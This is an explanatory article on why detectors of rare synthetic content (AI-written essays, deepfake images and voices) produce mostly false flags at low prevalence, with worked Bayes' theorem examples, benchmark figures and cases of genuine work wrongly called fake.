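# Base rates and false accusations in the detection of rare synthetic content

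## What a detector's flag means when the target is rare

Detectors of synthetic content are programs that judge whether a machine or a person produced a text, image, voice recording or video. Teachers use them on essays, and online platforms and newsrooms use them on pictures and recordings. Companies that deploy AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, use similar tools called monitors to check the record of an agent's work for actions against the intent of the people it works for. All these tools miss some of what they look for and flag some items that are genuine or harmless.

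A flag is a detector's positive result on one item. How much to trust it depends on the detector's error rates and on how common the target is among the items screened. When the target is rare, most flags can be false even if the detector is right about nearly every item, because a small error rate across many genuine items can produce more false flags than there are synthetic items. The same arithmetic applies to screening tests for rare diseases, and many of the classic examples come from medicine.

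The arithmetic below concerns flags, not accusations. A false accusation is a charge that someone brings against a person whose work or media was genuine, and a second reading, an interview or a hearing may come between the flag and any charge.

### Ten thousand essays

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes a hypothetical detector with a yes-or-no output. It flags 95% of AI-generated essays (its true-positive rate, or sensitivity) and 5% of human-written essays (its false-positive rate). Schnell applies it to two pools of 10,000 essays that differ only in prevalence, or base rate, which is the share of screened items that are what the detector looks for. AI-generated essays make up 1% of one pool and 50% of the other. The table adds a pool at 10%, with the same error rates.

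| | 1% prevalence | 10% prevalence | 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated essays | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Correct flags (95% of these) | 95 | 950 | 4,750 |
| Human-written essays | 9,900 | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| False flags (5% of these) | 495 | 450 | 250 |
| All flags | 590 | 1,400 | 5,000 |
| Precision | 16% | 68% | 95% |
| Correct verdicts of either kind | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,500 |

Precision, which medical writers call positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct. In a pool of 10,000 essays at 1% prevalence, the detector flags 95 of the 100 AI essays. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 human essays, or 495, so only 95 of its 590 flags (16%) are correct. In the evenly split pool, 95% of the same detector's flags are correct.

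The advertised 95% is the true-positive rate, the probability that the detector flags an essay given that AI wrote it. An instructor who reads it as the probability that a flagged student used AI has reversed the conditional probability. In Schnell's example the two probabilities are equal at a prevalence of 50%, so a developer who tests this detector on equal numbers of human and AI essays will not see a difference between them.

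Most real detectors compute a score and flag an item when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate, but it also lowers the true-positive rate because the scores of human and AI texts overlap. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces figures from RAID, a benchmark for text detectors, that show what happens when a user simply picks a round number as the threshold. At 0.25, the detector FastDetectGPT wrongly flagged 47.3% of human texts, and at 0.95 it flagged 1.7%. At 0.5, the detector Binoculars flagged almost none of the human texts and another, LLMDet, flagged 96% of them, so a score of 0.5 evidently means different things in the two detectors.

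Schnell points out that a reading of "98% AI-generated" might be a transformed model score, a percentile within some reference collection, or an estimate of how many sentences look machine-made. It can be the probability that AI wrote the essay only if someone has built in an assumption about prevalence. Calibrating the detector on equal numbers of human and AI texts assumes a prevalence of 50%, which may be far off in a particular classroom.

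### Bayes' theorem and the tolerable false-positive rate

The table generalises easily. Write π for the prevalence, TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate. Of N screened items, πN are synthetic, and the detector flags TPR × πN of them. The other (1 − π)N are genuine, and the detector flags FPR × (1 − π)N of those. Precision is the first count divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels:

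precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for reversing a conditional probability, applied to two classes and a yes-or-no result. Dividing the correct flags by the false ones, instead of by all flags, gives the odds form, which is easier to work in one's head:

odds that a flag is correct = (π / (1 − π)) × (TPR / FPR)

The fraction π / (1 − π) is the prior odds, the odds that an item is synthetic before the detector checks it. TPR / FPR is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a flag multiplies those odds. For Schnell's detector, it is 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. At 1% prevalence, the prior odds are 1 to 99, and a flag raises them to 19 to 99, a 16% probability that the item is synthetic. At 50%, they start at 1 to 1 and rise to 19 to 1, or 95%. A flag is good evidence, and equally strong in both pools, but it would have to multiply odds of 1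 to 99 by 99 to make them even. At 5% prevalence, the prior odds are 1 to 19, so half of the detector's flags are right.

Rearranging the odds form gives the highest false-positive rate that a user can tolerate. To have at least a share q of flags correct, the detector needs

FPR ≤ TPR × (π / (1 − π)) × ((1 − q) / q)

At a prevalence of 1% and a sensitivity of 95%, at least half of the flags are right only if the false-positive rate is about 0.96% or lower. For 95% of flags to be right, the rate can be at most about 0.05%, or one human essay in 2,000. In a batch of 10,000 essays, the detector would correctly flag 95 of the 100 synthetic ones, so it could wrongly flag only five of the 9,900 human ones. Schnell's imaginary detector has a false-positive rate of 5%, which is about a hundred times too high for that target.

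Better sensitivity hardly helps. If the detector caught every AI essay, half its flags would be wrong at a false-positive rate of 1.01% instead of 0.96%. As a rough rule, most flags for a rare target are wrong unless the false-positive rate is below the prevalence. At a prevalence of one in a thousand, the false-positive rate would have to be below about 0.1%.

Rates that low are also hard to verify. If a detector flags none of 1,000 human essays, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that its false positive rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 human essays without a false flag.

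### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

People arguing about a detector tend to confuse the chance that it flags an innocent person, the share of its flags that are false, and the number of people it wrongly flags.

The risk that the detector flags a student who wrote their own essay is the false-positive rate, which is 5% in every column of the table. This risk does not depend on prevalence, because the student's essay gets the same score whether or not classmates used AI. The 5% is an average over writers, and some groups may face a higher rate, but each group's rate is also independent of prevalence.

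The share of flags that are false is one minus precision, and it depends heavily on prevalence: 84% in the pool with 1% AI essays, 32% at 10%, and 5% at 50%. The detector wrongly flags FPR × (1 − π) × N people. This number also falls as prevalence rises, from 495 to 450 to 250 in the table, but while the target is rare it depends far more on N, the number of items screened.

Readers can confuse the false-positive rate with the share of flags that are false, in either direction. Someone who reads that 84% of flags are false may conclude that an honest student has an 84% risk of being flagged, when the risk is 5%. A university that reads of a 5% false-positive rate may conclude that 5% of its flagged students are innocent, when the actual share in the 1% pool is about 17 times higher. If prevalence falls from 1% to 0.1%, precision drops from 16% to under 2%, while the number of false flags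 rises only from 495 to about 500. Honest students would not notice this change, but a committee deciding what a flag means should take it into account.

### Why accuracy and AUROC miss the problem

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 95% in each of the three pools above, so a buyer who looks only at accuracy cannot tell a pool where flags are nearly always right from one where five in six are wrong. In the 1% pool, a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate, which is higher than Schnell's detector.

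Researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) instead. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area equals the chance that the detector scores a random synthetic item above a random genuine one. Because that comparison always takes one item from each class, the proportion of synthetic items in the pool does not affect it. This makes it easier to compare detectors across test sets with different proportions, but it also means that most of a detector's flags can be false even when its AUROC is high. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image-analysis software, includes a simulation with a rare positive class in which AUROC is 0.95 but average precision, a summary of precision across thresholds, is only 0.32. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors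 of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports a similar gap for a real detector, with an AUROC of 0.879 and a precision of 0.076 at 2% prevalence.

*Beyond Easy Wins* (Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee, 2025) objects that AUROC gives equal weight to the whole curve, including false-positive rates at which nobody would run a text detector. The paper proposes a weighted version in which the weight has fallen by half at a false-positive rate of 5%. This is an improvement, but about 87% of the weight still lies on false-positive rates above 1%. If 1% of the pool is synthetic, the false-positive rate must be about 1% or lower for half the flags to be right.

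Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, measured how far AUROC and usable performance can diverge. They collected 1,800 human texts and had four language models write new texts on the same topics and also rewrite the human ones. They measured what share of the machine output each detector caught at a threshold that flags 1% of the human originals. On text that the models wrote from scratch, FastDetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.990 and caught 91.2%. On rewritten human text, its AUROC was 0.874, but it caught only 30.8%. (Whether rewritten human text should count as AI text is a policy question.) At a prevalence of 1%, these rates imply a precision of 48% for text written from scratch, so a flag would be slightly more likely to be wrong than right despite the AUROC of 0.990. For the rewrites, the implied precision is 24%.

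One common response is to switch to the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the true-positive rate and does vary with prevalence. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) disputes that this area is the better metric whenever one class is rare, though the curve may well match the goals of a particular deployment better. Someone deciding what to do about a flag needs the two error rates at the threshold in use and an estimate of the prevalence, rather than either area.

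### The base-rate fallacy

People tend to ignore prevalence even when they are told what it is, an error called the base-rate fallacy or base-rate neglect. *"Numbers Traps" in Clinical Practice* (NEJM CardioExchange, 2011) describes the classic experiment, which Casscells and colleagues published in 1978. They told 60 Harvard medical students, residents and attending physicians that a disease affects one person in 1,000 and that the test for it has a false-positive rate of 5%, then asked how likely a person who tests positive is to have the disease. Eleven gave the correct answer, 2%, and 27 answered 95%. The answer is 2% because, among 1,000 people, one has the disease and about 50 healthy people also test positive. *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* (Science News) reports that when other researchers repeated the question in 2014, 14 of 61 physicians, hospital staff and students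 got it right.

The question never states the test's sensitivity, and 2% is correct only if the test catches practically every patient. The psychologists Cosmides and Tooby later put the original wording to 25 Stanford undergraduates, and three answered correctly. They also tried a version that used counts: one in 1,000 people has the disease, the test is always positive for those who have it, and 50 of every 1,000 healthy people test positive too. This time 19 of 25 were right. The new wording also stated the sensitivity, so the counts may not account for all of the gain. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a later paper, reports that counts help somewhat but cites a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs in which 76% of participants still failed to work out the predictive value.

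Agoritsas, Courvoisier and colleagues (2011), in *Does prevalence matter to physicians in estimating post-test probability of disease?*, tested more directly whether physicians neglect prevalence. They described a test with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate to 1,361 physicians and randomly varied the stated prevalence from 1% to 95%, giving one group no figure. In every group, between 67% and 82% chose the same answer, a 95–99.9% probability of disease after a positive result. That was correct only at a prevalence of 25%, and at 1% the right answer is 50%. The researchers estimated that about 9% of the physicians knew how to do the calculation, and clinical experience made no difference. All these experiments concerned diseases, so their results apply only by analogy to teachers or moderators who read a detector's report. Still, it would be surprising if people with less training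 in diagnostic tests did much better.

### Axelsson's argument about alarms

The same problem arises in intrusion detection, where software reads a network's logs and raises an alarm at signs of an attack. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million audit records, or log entries, a day. If two intrusions happen each day and each leaves traces in ten records, 20 records in a million come from intrusions, a prevalence of 1 in 50,000.

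Axelsson calls precision the Bayesian detection rate. Even if the system catches every intrusive record, the false-alarm rate has to be near 1 in 100,000 for about two thirds of alarms to be real. At that rate, the million records produce 20 true alarms and 10 false ones. (The 1999 text prints "0.66%" beside the words "two thirds", but the 2000 journal version has the correct figure, 66%.) With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, precision is 58%, so sensitivity again matters little compared with the false-alarm rate. When the system raises no alarm in this scenario, it is almost always right, because intrusions are so rare.

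Axelsson thought one security officer with other duties might in principle cope with 100 false alarms a day. But with at most two real intrusions a day, only about 2% of alarms would be genuine, and Axelsson expected the officer to stop paying attention long before the share fell that low. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), draws on research into operators of power stations and other industrial plants, and suggests that most people would have lost faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. It also acknowledges that nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security.

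The 2000 article then compares the requirement with published tests. Several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. A few came close to the target, including the best performer in an evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Axelsson left open how well those results would hold outside the test.

The weakest part of the argument is its estimate of prevalence. Two intrusions a day is an educated guess, and Axelsson calls the underlying probabilities subjective. The figure of 1 in 100,000 is also low largely because of the choice of unit. If the system gave one verdict per user per day, two compromised accounts among 24 users would make the prevalence about 8%, and a false-alarm rate of 4.5% would be low enough for two thirds of alarms to be real. That is one false alarm a day and two true ones, the same ratio as before. Axelsson's advice to judge false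 alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to detect, rather than the number of false alarms that could possibly occur, applies with either unit.

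## Synthetic images, video and voices: detectors tested mostly on fakes

Test sets for deepfakes, which are synthetic or altered images, videos and voice recordings that look or sound genuine, tend to contain more fakes than genuine samples, whereas attacks are usually the minority in test data for intrusion detection. *SoK*, a 2024 survey by Layton, Tucker and colleagues at the University of Florida, compares 45 deepfake datasets with 15 widely cited intrusion-detection datasets. Fakes make up at least half of the test data in 32 of the 45 deepfake sets, while attacks make up less than a quarter in nine of the 15 intrusion sets. The imbalance is greatest for voices, with fakes making up about 88% of the samples in the speech sets and about 97% of the evaluation data in ASVspoof 2021, a leading benchmark for fake speech.

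Test sets consist mostly of fakes partly because a developer can generate many fakes from one genuine recording. Developers also had no real-world proportion to match, because nobody had measured how common deepfakes are online. With so few genuine recordings in the test, false alarms have little effect on a detector's accuracy or precision. A program that flagged every recording in ASVspoof's evaluation data as fake would have 97% accuracy and 97% precision.

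Fakes also make up 90% of ASVspoof's training data, which seems to make detectors more likely to label recordings as fake. Layton and colleagues trained the detector RawNet2 on that data and ran it on almost 150,000 genuine recordings from other public collections. It flagged 54.4% of them. After they added genuine speech until it made up three quarters of the training data, the rate fell to 0.09%. Some of this improvement may come from the detector learning to recognise recordings from LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection that supplied both the added speech and part of the new test set. Another detector that they retrained in the same way caught fewer fakes than before.

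### The equal error rate

About 90% of the speech datasets in the survey use the equal error rate (EER), and about half use no other measure. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the false-positive rate equals the share of fakes that the detector misses. A detector with an EER of 4% has a threshold at which it flags 4% of genuine recordings and misses 4% of fakes. None of the 15 intrusion-detection datasets uses the EER, and international biometrics standards now deprecate it.

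Like AUROC, the EER does not depend on prevalence. It also describes performance at a single threshold, which may not be the one in use. Layton and colleagues retrained two of ASVspoof's baseline detectors, LFCC-GMM and LFCC-LCNN, and measured similar EERs of 25.5% and 22.9%. At the default threshold of 0.5, however, LFCC-GMM caught 44% of the fakes and flagged 8.8% of the genuine recordings, while LFCC-LCNN caught 95% and flagged 42%. A buyer who saw only the EERs would not know that LFCC-LCNN raises almost five times as many false alarms as LFCC-GMM at that threshold.

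### Four fake calls a month

Layton and colleagues illustrate such figures with a hypothetical call centre that receives 4,400 calls a month and screens each one for a synthetic voice. An employee checks every flagged call by hand. They assume that one call in 1,074 is fake, or about four a month. They derived that rate from benchmarks of call-centre fraud, so the real prevalence of synthetic voices would presumably be lower if some fraudsters use their own voices.

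Suppose the centre chooses SSL-wav2vec, the detector with the best published EER (2.85%, although Layton and colleagues got 4.14% when they retrained it). At the default threshold, it has a sensitivity of 99.9% and a false-positive rate of 26.9%. It catches all four fake calls but wrongly flags 1,182 genuine callers, so only about one flag in 300 is correct. The likelihood ratio of 3.7 is far too low to make a flagged call likely to be fake when the prior odds are 1 to 1,073. On a test set with 97% fakes, more than 99% of flags would be correct at the same error rates.

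If the centre chooses LFCC-GMM instead, it catches two of the four fakes and wrongly flags 387 callers, so about one flag in 200 is right. (The paper's text prints 38, but the false-positive rate of 8.8% gives 387, as do Layton and colleagues' slides.) Layton and colleagues conclude that a centre worried about its employees' workload would do better with LFCC-GMM, despite its much worse EER, and one determined to catch every fake would do better with SSL-wav2vec.

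Much of this result comes from the default threshold. The table compares it with the equal-error threshold, based on each detector's measured EER. The last column uses another scenario from the slides, in which one call in 11 is fake.

| Detector and threshold | Fakes caught, of 4 | Genuine callers flagged | Precision | Precision if 1 call in 11 is fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-wav2vec, default | 4 | 1,182 | 0.3% | 27% |
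| LFCC-GMM, default | 2 | 387 | 0.5% | 34% |
| SSL-wav2vec, equal-error | about 4 | 182 | 2% | 70% |
| LFCC-GMM, equal-error | 3 | 1,121 | 0.3% | 23% |

At the equal-error threshold, SSL-wav2vec flags 182 genuine callers instead of 1,182 and still catches nearly every fake. Its precision rises about sixfold to 2%, which is still poor. LFCC-GMM's apparent advantage also disappears. It catches 44% of fakes while flagging 8.8% of genuine callers, whereas SSL-wav2vec would catch at least 96% if the centre let it flag the same share. The detector with the lower EER was therefore the better one in this example, and the centre's mistake would be to leave its threshold at 0.5.

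Layton and colleagues tested how the threshold affected RawNet2. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.99 reduced the false-positive rate from 36.2% to 0.99%, but it also reduced sensitivity from 95.9% to 53%, so the detector missed almost half of the fakes. At a prevalence of around 0.1%, precision rose from 0.26% to 4.9%, which means about 19 in 20 flags were still wrong.

Better detectors help, but perhaps less than their developers hope. According to the slides, some detectors already had published EERs below 1%. With an EER of 1%, the call centre would flag about 44 genuine callers and four fake ones each month, a precision of 8%. An employee can check 48 calls a month without much trouble, so such a detector could be useful if the centre rang customers back. It could be quite unfair to customers if the centre froze their accounts automatically.

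### The best threshold for images depends on prevalence

In Layton and colleagues' other example, which concerns images on social media, the detector looks excellent. In published benchmarks, it catches 90% of fakes with a false-positive rate of 0.1% at one threshold, and 83% with a false-positive rate of 0.01% at a stricter one. The researchers assume that the detector checks only images from known fake-news sites and that half of those images are fake. Out of 1,000 images, it then catches 450 fakes at the looser threshold and 415 at the stricter one, with practically no false flags at either. The researchers prefer the looser threshold, which is sensible because the stricter one misses 35 more fakes and prevents almost no false flags.

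The choice of threshold looks different when the same detector runs on ordinary uploads. Suppose one image in 10,000 is fake, so a million images include 100 fakes. At the looser threshold, the detector catches 90 of them and wrongly flags about 1,000 genuine images, a precision of 8%. At the stricter threshold, it catches 83 and wrongly flags about 100, a precision of 45%. By switching to the stricter threshold, the platform would miss seven more fakes but make about 900 fewer false flags. To have good evidence that the false-positive rate is as low as 0.01%, it would need to test about 30,000 genuine images without a single false flag.

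Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give an example with less extreme numbers in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review of detection and provenance methods. At a prevalence of 1%, a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate is right about 48% of the time when it flags an image. They argue that such a score may justify a closer look at an image but is far too weak for a public accusation.

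The calculation also assumes that a detector's error rates stay the same when the images change, and Jia and colleagues collect plenty of evidence that they may not. The detector FatFormer was 98.2% accurate on one standard benchmark and 76.7% accurate on another. Several older methods caught between 0.1% and 46.3% of re-digitised fakes, such as photographs of a fake image on a screen. Performance is just as unstable for video, where the detector I3D had an AUROC of 0.891 on videos that a model had generated from a still image and 0.612 on videos from closed-source generators.

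### False flags on genuine photographs in 2026

Newer image benchmarks include enough genuine photographs to measure false alarms. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors on 638 genuine photographs and 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images on similar subjects. The AI images had circulated online, many of them in support of false claims about news events. Ten of the detectors were conventional image classifiers. The other 14 were multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images, and six of those were specially trained in forensics.

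| | Mean false-positive rate (range) | Mean share of fakes caught | Implied precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 11.6% (1.7–26.5%) | 27.6% | 2% |
| Forensic multimodal models | 17.8% (3.1–49.5%) | 38.7% | 2% |
| General multimodal models | 5.6% (1.4–16.6%) | 51.9% | 9% |

The last column applies Bayes' theorem to the group means, but individual systems vary a great deal. Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash had the best result of the 24, catching 60% of the fakes and flagging 1.6% of the genuine photographs. At 1% prevalence, that implies a precision of 28%, so most of its flags would be wrong. At the other extreme, a classifier called PGC caught 15.5% of the fakes and flagged 14.6% of the genuine photographs, so its flags were almost worthless as evidence at any prevalence.

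These rates may not apply to ordinary photographs such as holiday snapshots. The genuine photographs include unusual public events, and the fakes had already been exposed, which might favour models that know the stories behind them. When Kimi-K3, one of the general models, correctly rejected an image of the Hollywood sign on fire, part of its explanation was that the sign had survived the wildfire. The classifiers also ran at a fixed threshold of 0.5, and default thresholds can be misleading, as the call-centre example shows.

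von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, looked at the threshold problem directly. They took eleven published detectors and their own variant of one of them, and ran these on 9,115 smartphone photographs from the web (only 738 for DIRE, which needs far more computation). They set each threshold at the equal-error point of a separate test set. When that set contained images from generators of around 2019, five of the twelve detectors flagged 11% or fewer of the phone photographs. When it contained modern AI images instead, the same five flagged between 17% and 91%. One of them, UnivFD, went from 0.2% to 39.1% on identical photographs.

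Neither figure for UnivFD is a fair guide to its usefulness. At the threshold that gave 0.2%, it detected essentially no modern fakes. The 39.1% is high because the detector barely separates modern AI images from genuine ones (its AUROC is 0.600), so an equal-error threshold makes both error rates high. A cautious user could choose a stricter threshold, but would then miss nearly all the fakes. When von Stryk and Keuper fixed the false-positive rate at 1% on the modern test set, none of the twelve detectors caught more than 3.8% of them.

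Most of the phones in that collection are old, and only 0.03% of the photographs with a known phone model came from phones released since 2021. Detectors may do worse on newer cameras. *Deepfakes* (2025), an earlier position paper that Keuper co-wrote, reports that most detectors became much less accurate on raw photographs from the iPhone 13 and 15 Pro. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) explains that some phones now use generative models to fill in detail in zoomed or night-time shots, and that these models can invent content. A detector might correctly flag generated pixels in such a photograph, and the flag could still lead to a false accusation against the photographer.

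Commercial tools may do better than published research models, though the evidence is thin. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026), an audit for the company NewsGuard, tested five commercial tools on 15 authentic photographs related to the war between the US and Iran. ScamAI labeled six of them AI-generated, ZeroGPT three, and AI or Not one, while Hive and Sightengine labeled all 15 genuine. Overall, 13.3% of the verdicts were false positives. Because the sample was only 15 photographs, a tool that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate as high as 18%. Although Sightengine flagged no authentic photographs, it caught only five of 15 that the auditors had altered with AI to change their meaning. AI or Not caught all 15.

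The auditors also used AI tools to improve the lighting of the same photographs and blur their backgrounds. Hive and Sightengine flagged 27% of the results, and ScamAI flagged 93%. Whether these flags are false depends on what the user wants to know. A newsroom checking whether an event took place would consider them false, but a photography contest that bans AI editing would not.

ZeroGPT's chief executive told Blachez and colleagues that resizing and compression can cause false flags, and most images online have gone through both. *Déjà VAE* (2026) reports that every method it tested raised false alarms on degraded genuine photographs, and that a widely used benchmark overstates how well detectors perform on images in circulation. However, according to DIYPhotography's *This Is Why We Still Can't Trust AI Image Detectors 100%*, tests by the New York Times found that detectors were better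 at confirming real images than at catching fakes. That is reassuring for an individual photographer, but it does not show what proportion of flagged images are synthetic.

### People who look for fakes also find them in genuine images

An untrained person who checks the software's results as a safeguard may be a worse detector than the software. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested 136 members of the public on the kind of photographs that people submit in small civil disputes, such as those of damaged goods, spoiled food and receipts. Each participant judged ten genuine and ten synthetic photographs. They called 35.8% of the genuine photographs synthetic and missed 34.6% of the synthetic ones.

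Participants did worst on receipts, calling 51.3% of the real ones synthetic (95% confidence interval 42% to 60%). Those who gave reasons for rejecting a real receipt often pointed to creases, warped paper or uneven text, all of which are normal on a receipt carried in a pocket. Participants also called about 71% of the fake receipts synthetic, so the likelihood ratio was only 1.4. If one receipt in 100 were fake, a verdict of "synthetic" from one of these participants would raise the probability that a receipt was fake from 1% to about 1.4%.

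Participants could not zoom in and had none of the surrounding evidence a court or insurer would have. Half of the images were synthetic, and participants knew that some were, so people who rarely see fakes might judge differently.

Four general multimodal models classified the same images and made the opposite kind of error. None of them called any of the 200 genuine photographs synthetic. This is the best evidence so far that a detector of synthetic images can avoid false accusations, although zero errors in 200 photographs is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 1.5%. But the models had a strong bias towards calling images genuine. On average they caught 44% of the fakes, and only 5.9% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the generator whose images were hardest to detect.

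Yu and colleagues found higher false-positive rates for models of the same general type, possibly because news photographs look stranger than pictures of dented cars. Their prompt asked about editing as well as generation, and this broader question may also have raised the rates.

### Genuine work called fake

During the war with Iran, the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video of himself in a café to counter rumours that a missile had killed or maimed him. Blachez and colleagues report that social media users shared a result from Hive that gave a 96.9% probability that the video was AI-generated. Anti-Israel and pro-Iran accounts then cited it as proof that he was dead. Other footage of the café confirmed that the video was authentic. A filter or light edit that blurred the background had apparently triggered the flag. Hive was one of the two tools that falsely flagged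 none of NewsGuard's 15 photographs.

Artists have had similar trouble on a smaller scale. Willison (2024) quotes the illustrator Johanna Tarkela, who had been working for decades when a "detection site" labelled her work machine-made and people spread the result as fact. She asked accusers to look up an artist's name and compare the portfolio first. This is good advice, because a long record of similar work from before image generators existed considerably lowers the prior odds that a new image is synthetic, and a detector given only one image cannot use that record.

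Some accusations involve no detector. In December 2022 the digital artist Ben Moran posted a painting on r/Art, a Reddit forum with 22 million members. According to PC Gamer's *Artist banned from art subreddit because their work looked AI-generated*, a moderator accused Moran of posting AI art and banned the artist. The picture was a commission for a book cover, and Artnet News' *In an Ironic Twist, an Illustrator Was Banned From a Reddit Forum* (2023) reports that Moran had made it in Photoshop from a colleague's earlier draft.

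The judges of a photography contest made the same mistake with an iPhone picture by Suzi Dougherty. They disqualified it on a hunch and announced this publicly without asking her, according to DIYPhotography's *Photo contest dismisses iPhone photo for "being AI"*. The organisers apologised after complaints, but the contest had already closed and she could not re-enter the picture.

Such a charge may be hard to answer. *TRIED*, by anlen and Wojciak, draws on the work of a rapid-response group that helps journalists and fact-checkers with suspected deepfakes. It reports that online detectors wrongly flagged an authentic video of Phyo Min Thein, a former chief minister of Yangon in Myanmar. The group's own software also wrongly flagged a recording of Ghana's president, but its human experts caught the error. In another Ghanaian case, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a genuine video of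 his own speech as a deepfake. The experts concluded that the video was authentic but struggled to provide evidence, because analysts can point to traces of manipulation but have nothing comparable to show that a video is unaltered.

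## How often text detectors flag human writing

Most detectors of AI-written text use one of two methods. Some measure how predictable the words are. A language model can assign each word a probability given the words before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities, and is higher when the words are less likely. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so their prose tends to have low perplexity, which a detector can treat as a sign of AI. FastDetectGPT and Binoculars use more elaborate versions of this idea.

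Other detectors are classifiers that learn from large collections of human and AI text. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, distinguishes classifiers that use features chosen by a researcher, such as measures of style, from those that learn directly from the raw text. The second kind is usually slightly more accurate on familiar kinds of essay, but can be much less accurate on new topics, genres or language models. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tested three commercial detectors in June 2026, GPTZero relies on perplexity and how much it varies within a text, while Pangram and Originality.ai are trained classifiers. Pangram's developers also search for human texts that their detector tends to mistake for AI writing, called hard negatives, and retrain it on them.

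Asking a chatbot whether AI wrote an essay works badly. When Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-5 Nano as a detector in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, it flagged 46.7% of a set of research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before ChatGPT existed.

### The overlap between human and AI writing

No detector can reliably separate two sources that sometimes produce the same text. Schnell quantifies this with a thought experiment in which half of all essays come from a human source and half from an AI source. The human source produces a given essay x with probability P_H(x), and the AI source with probability P_A(x). An ideal detector has access to both distributions and attributes each essay to the source more likely to produce it. It is wrong only when the less likely source wrote the essay, so its total error is half the sum, over all possible essays,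 of the smaller of the two probabilities.

That sum is the overlap between the distributions. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if no essay could come from both. Total variation (TV), a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, is one minus the overlap, so

smallest possible average error = ½ × (1 − TV)

Even an ideal detector does no better than a coin toss when the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI essays is 0, and it still gets 5% of essays wrong when TV is 0.9. Perfect detection would require that the AI could never produce an essay that a person might write.

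This kind of result does not prove that AI detection is impossible, though people sometimes cite it as proof. The formula does not give the size of the overlap, which can only be measured by experiment. The overlap also depends on what the detector can examine. Two sources that are hard to tell apart from one sentence may be easy to tell apart from a thousand words.

The formula also sets no minimum for the false-positive rate. The average error is half the sum of the false-positive rate and the share of AI essays that the detector misses, so those two rates must add up to at least 1 − TV. A detector can be set to flag almost no human essays, but it will then miss more AI essays.

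Schnell's more practical objection is that human writing has no single distribution. A schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on a fifteenth draft and a scientist writing in a second language produce very different prose, and language models also differ from one another. A detector can distinguish one group of people from one model almost perfectly but do badly with another group and model.

### Non-native writers

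The best-known example of detectors wrongly flagging human writing dates from March 2023. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors, including GPTZero and Originality.ai, on 91 practice or test essays for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by eighth-grade pupils in the United States. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese education forum and dated from 2020 or earlier. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026), which revisits the question with Czech texts, gives the average false-positive rates as 61.3% for the TOEFL essays and 5.1% for the American ones.

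With a false-positive rate of 61.3%, even a detector that caught every AI essay would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.6, so a flag on an essay by one of these writers would have been very weak evidence that AI wrote it.

Liang and colleagues attributed the false positives to low perplexity, which means that a language model finds the text easy to predict. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which lowers perplexity. The 18 TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, the average false-positive rate fell to about 12%. When they asked it to simplify the American essays, the rate rose from about 5% to 57%.

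The study was small, as its authors acknowledge, and most of the detectors used GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The two groups of writers differed in age, topic and task as well as in native language. The results are a good record of how several popular tools performed in early 2023, but people still cite them as if they described current tools. For example, *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, Do's blog post for the UK's Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), opens with the 61% figure and concludes that false-positive rates are worst for students who learned English later.

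In 2024, Yang Jiang and colleagues at ETS, which runs the TOEFL and the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), got a very different result with detectors they built specifically for GRE essays. ETS reports that these detectors identified ChatGPT's essays with close to 100% accuracy. According to Schnell, the researchers found no evidence that the detectors disadvantaged non-native writers.

Both results can be right because the two groups tested different kinds of detector. Liang and colleagues ran general-purpose tools on essays that the tools' developers may never have considered. Jiang and colleagues developed and tested their detectors on essays from one exam. Hao explains that an exam makes detection easier because the questions are fixed, candidates write under supervision and within a time limit, and the testing company has plenty of genuine essays to train on. A detector trained on essays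 by many non-native candidates may learn that people also write plain, predictable English. A university that runs a commercial tool on coursework cannot assume that it has the same advantage.

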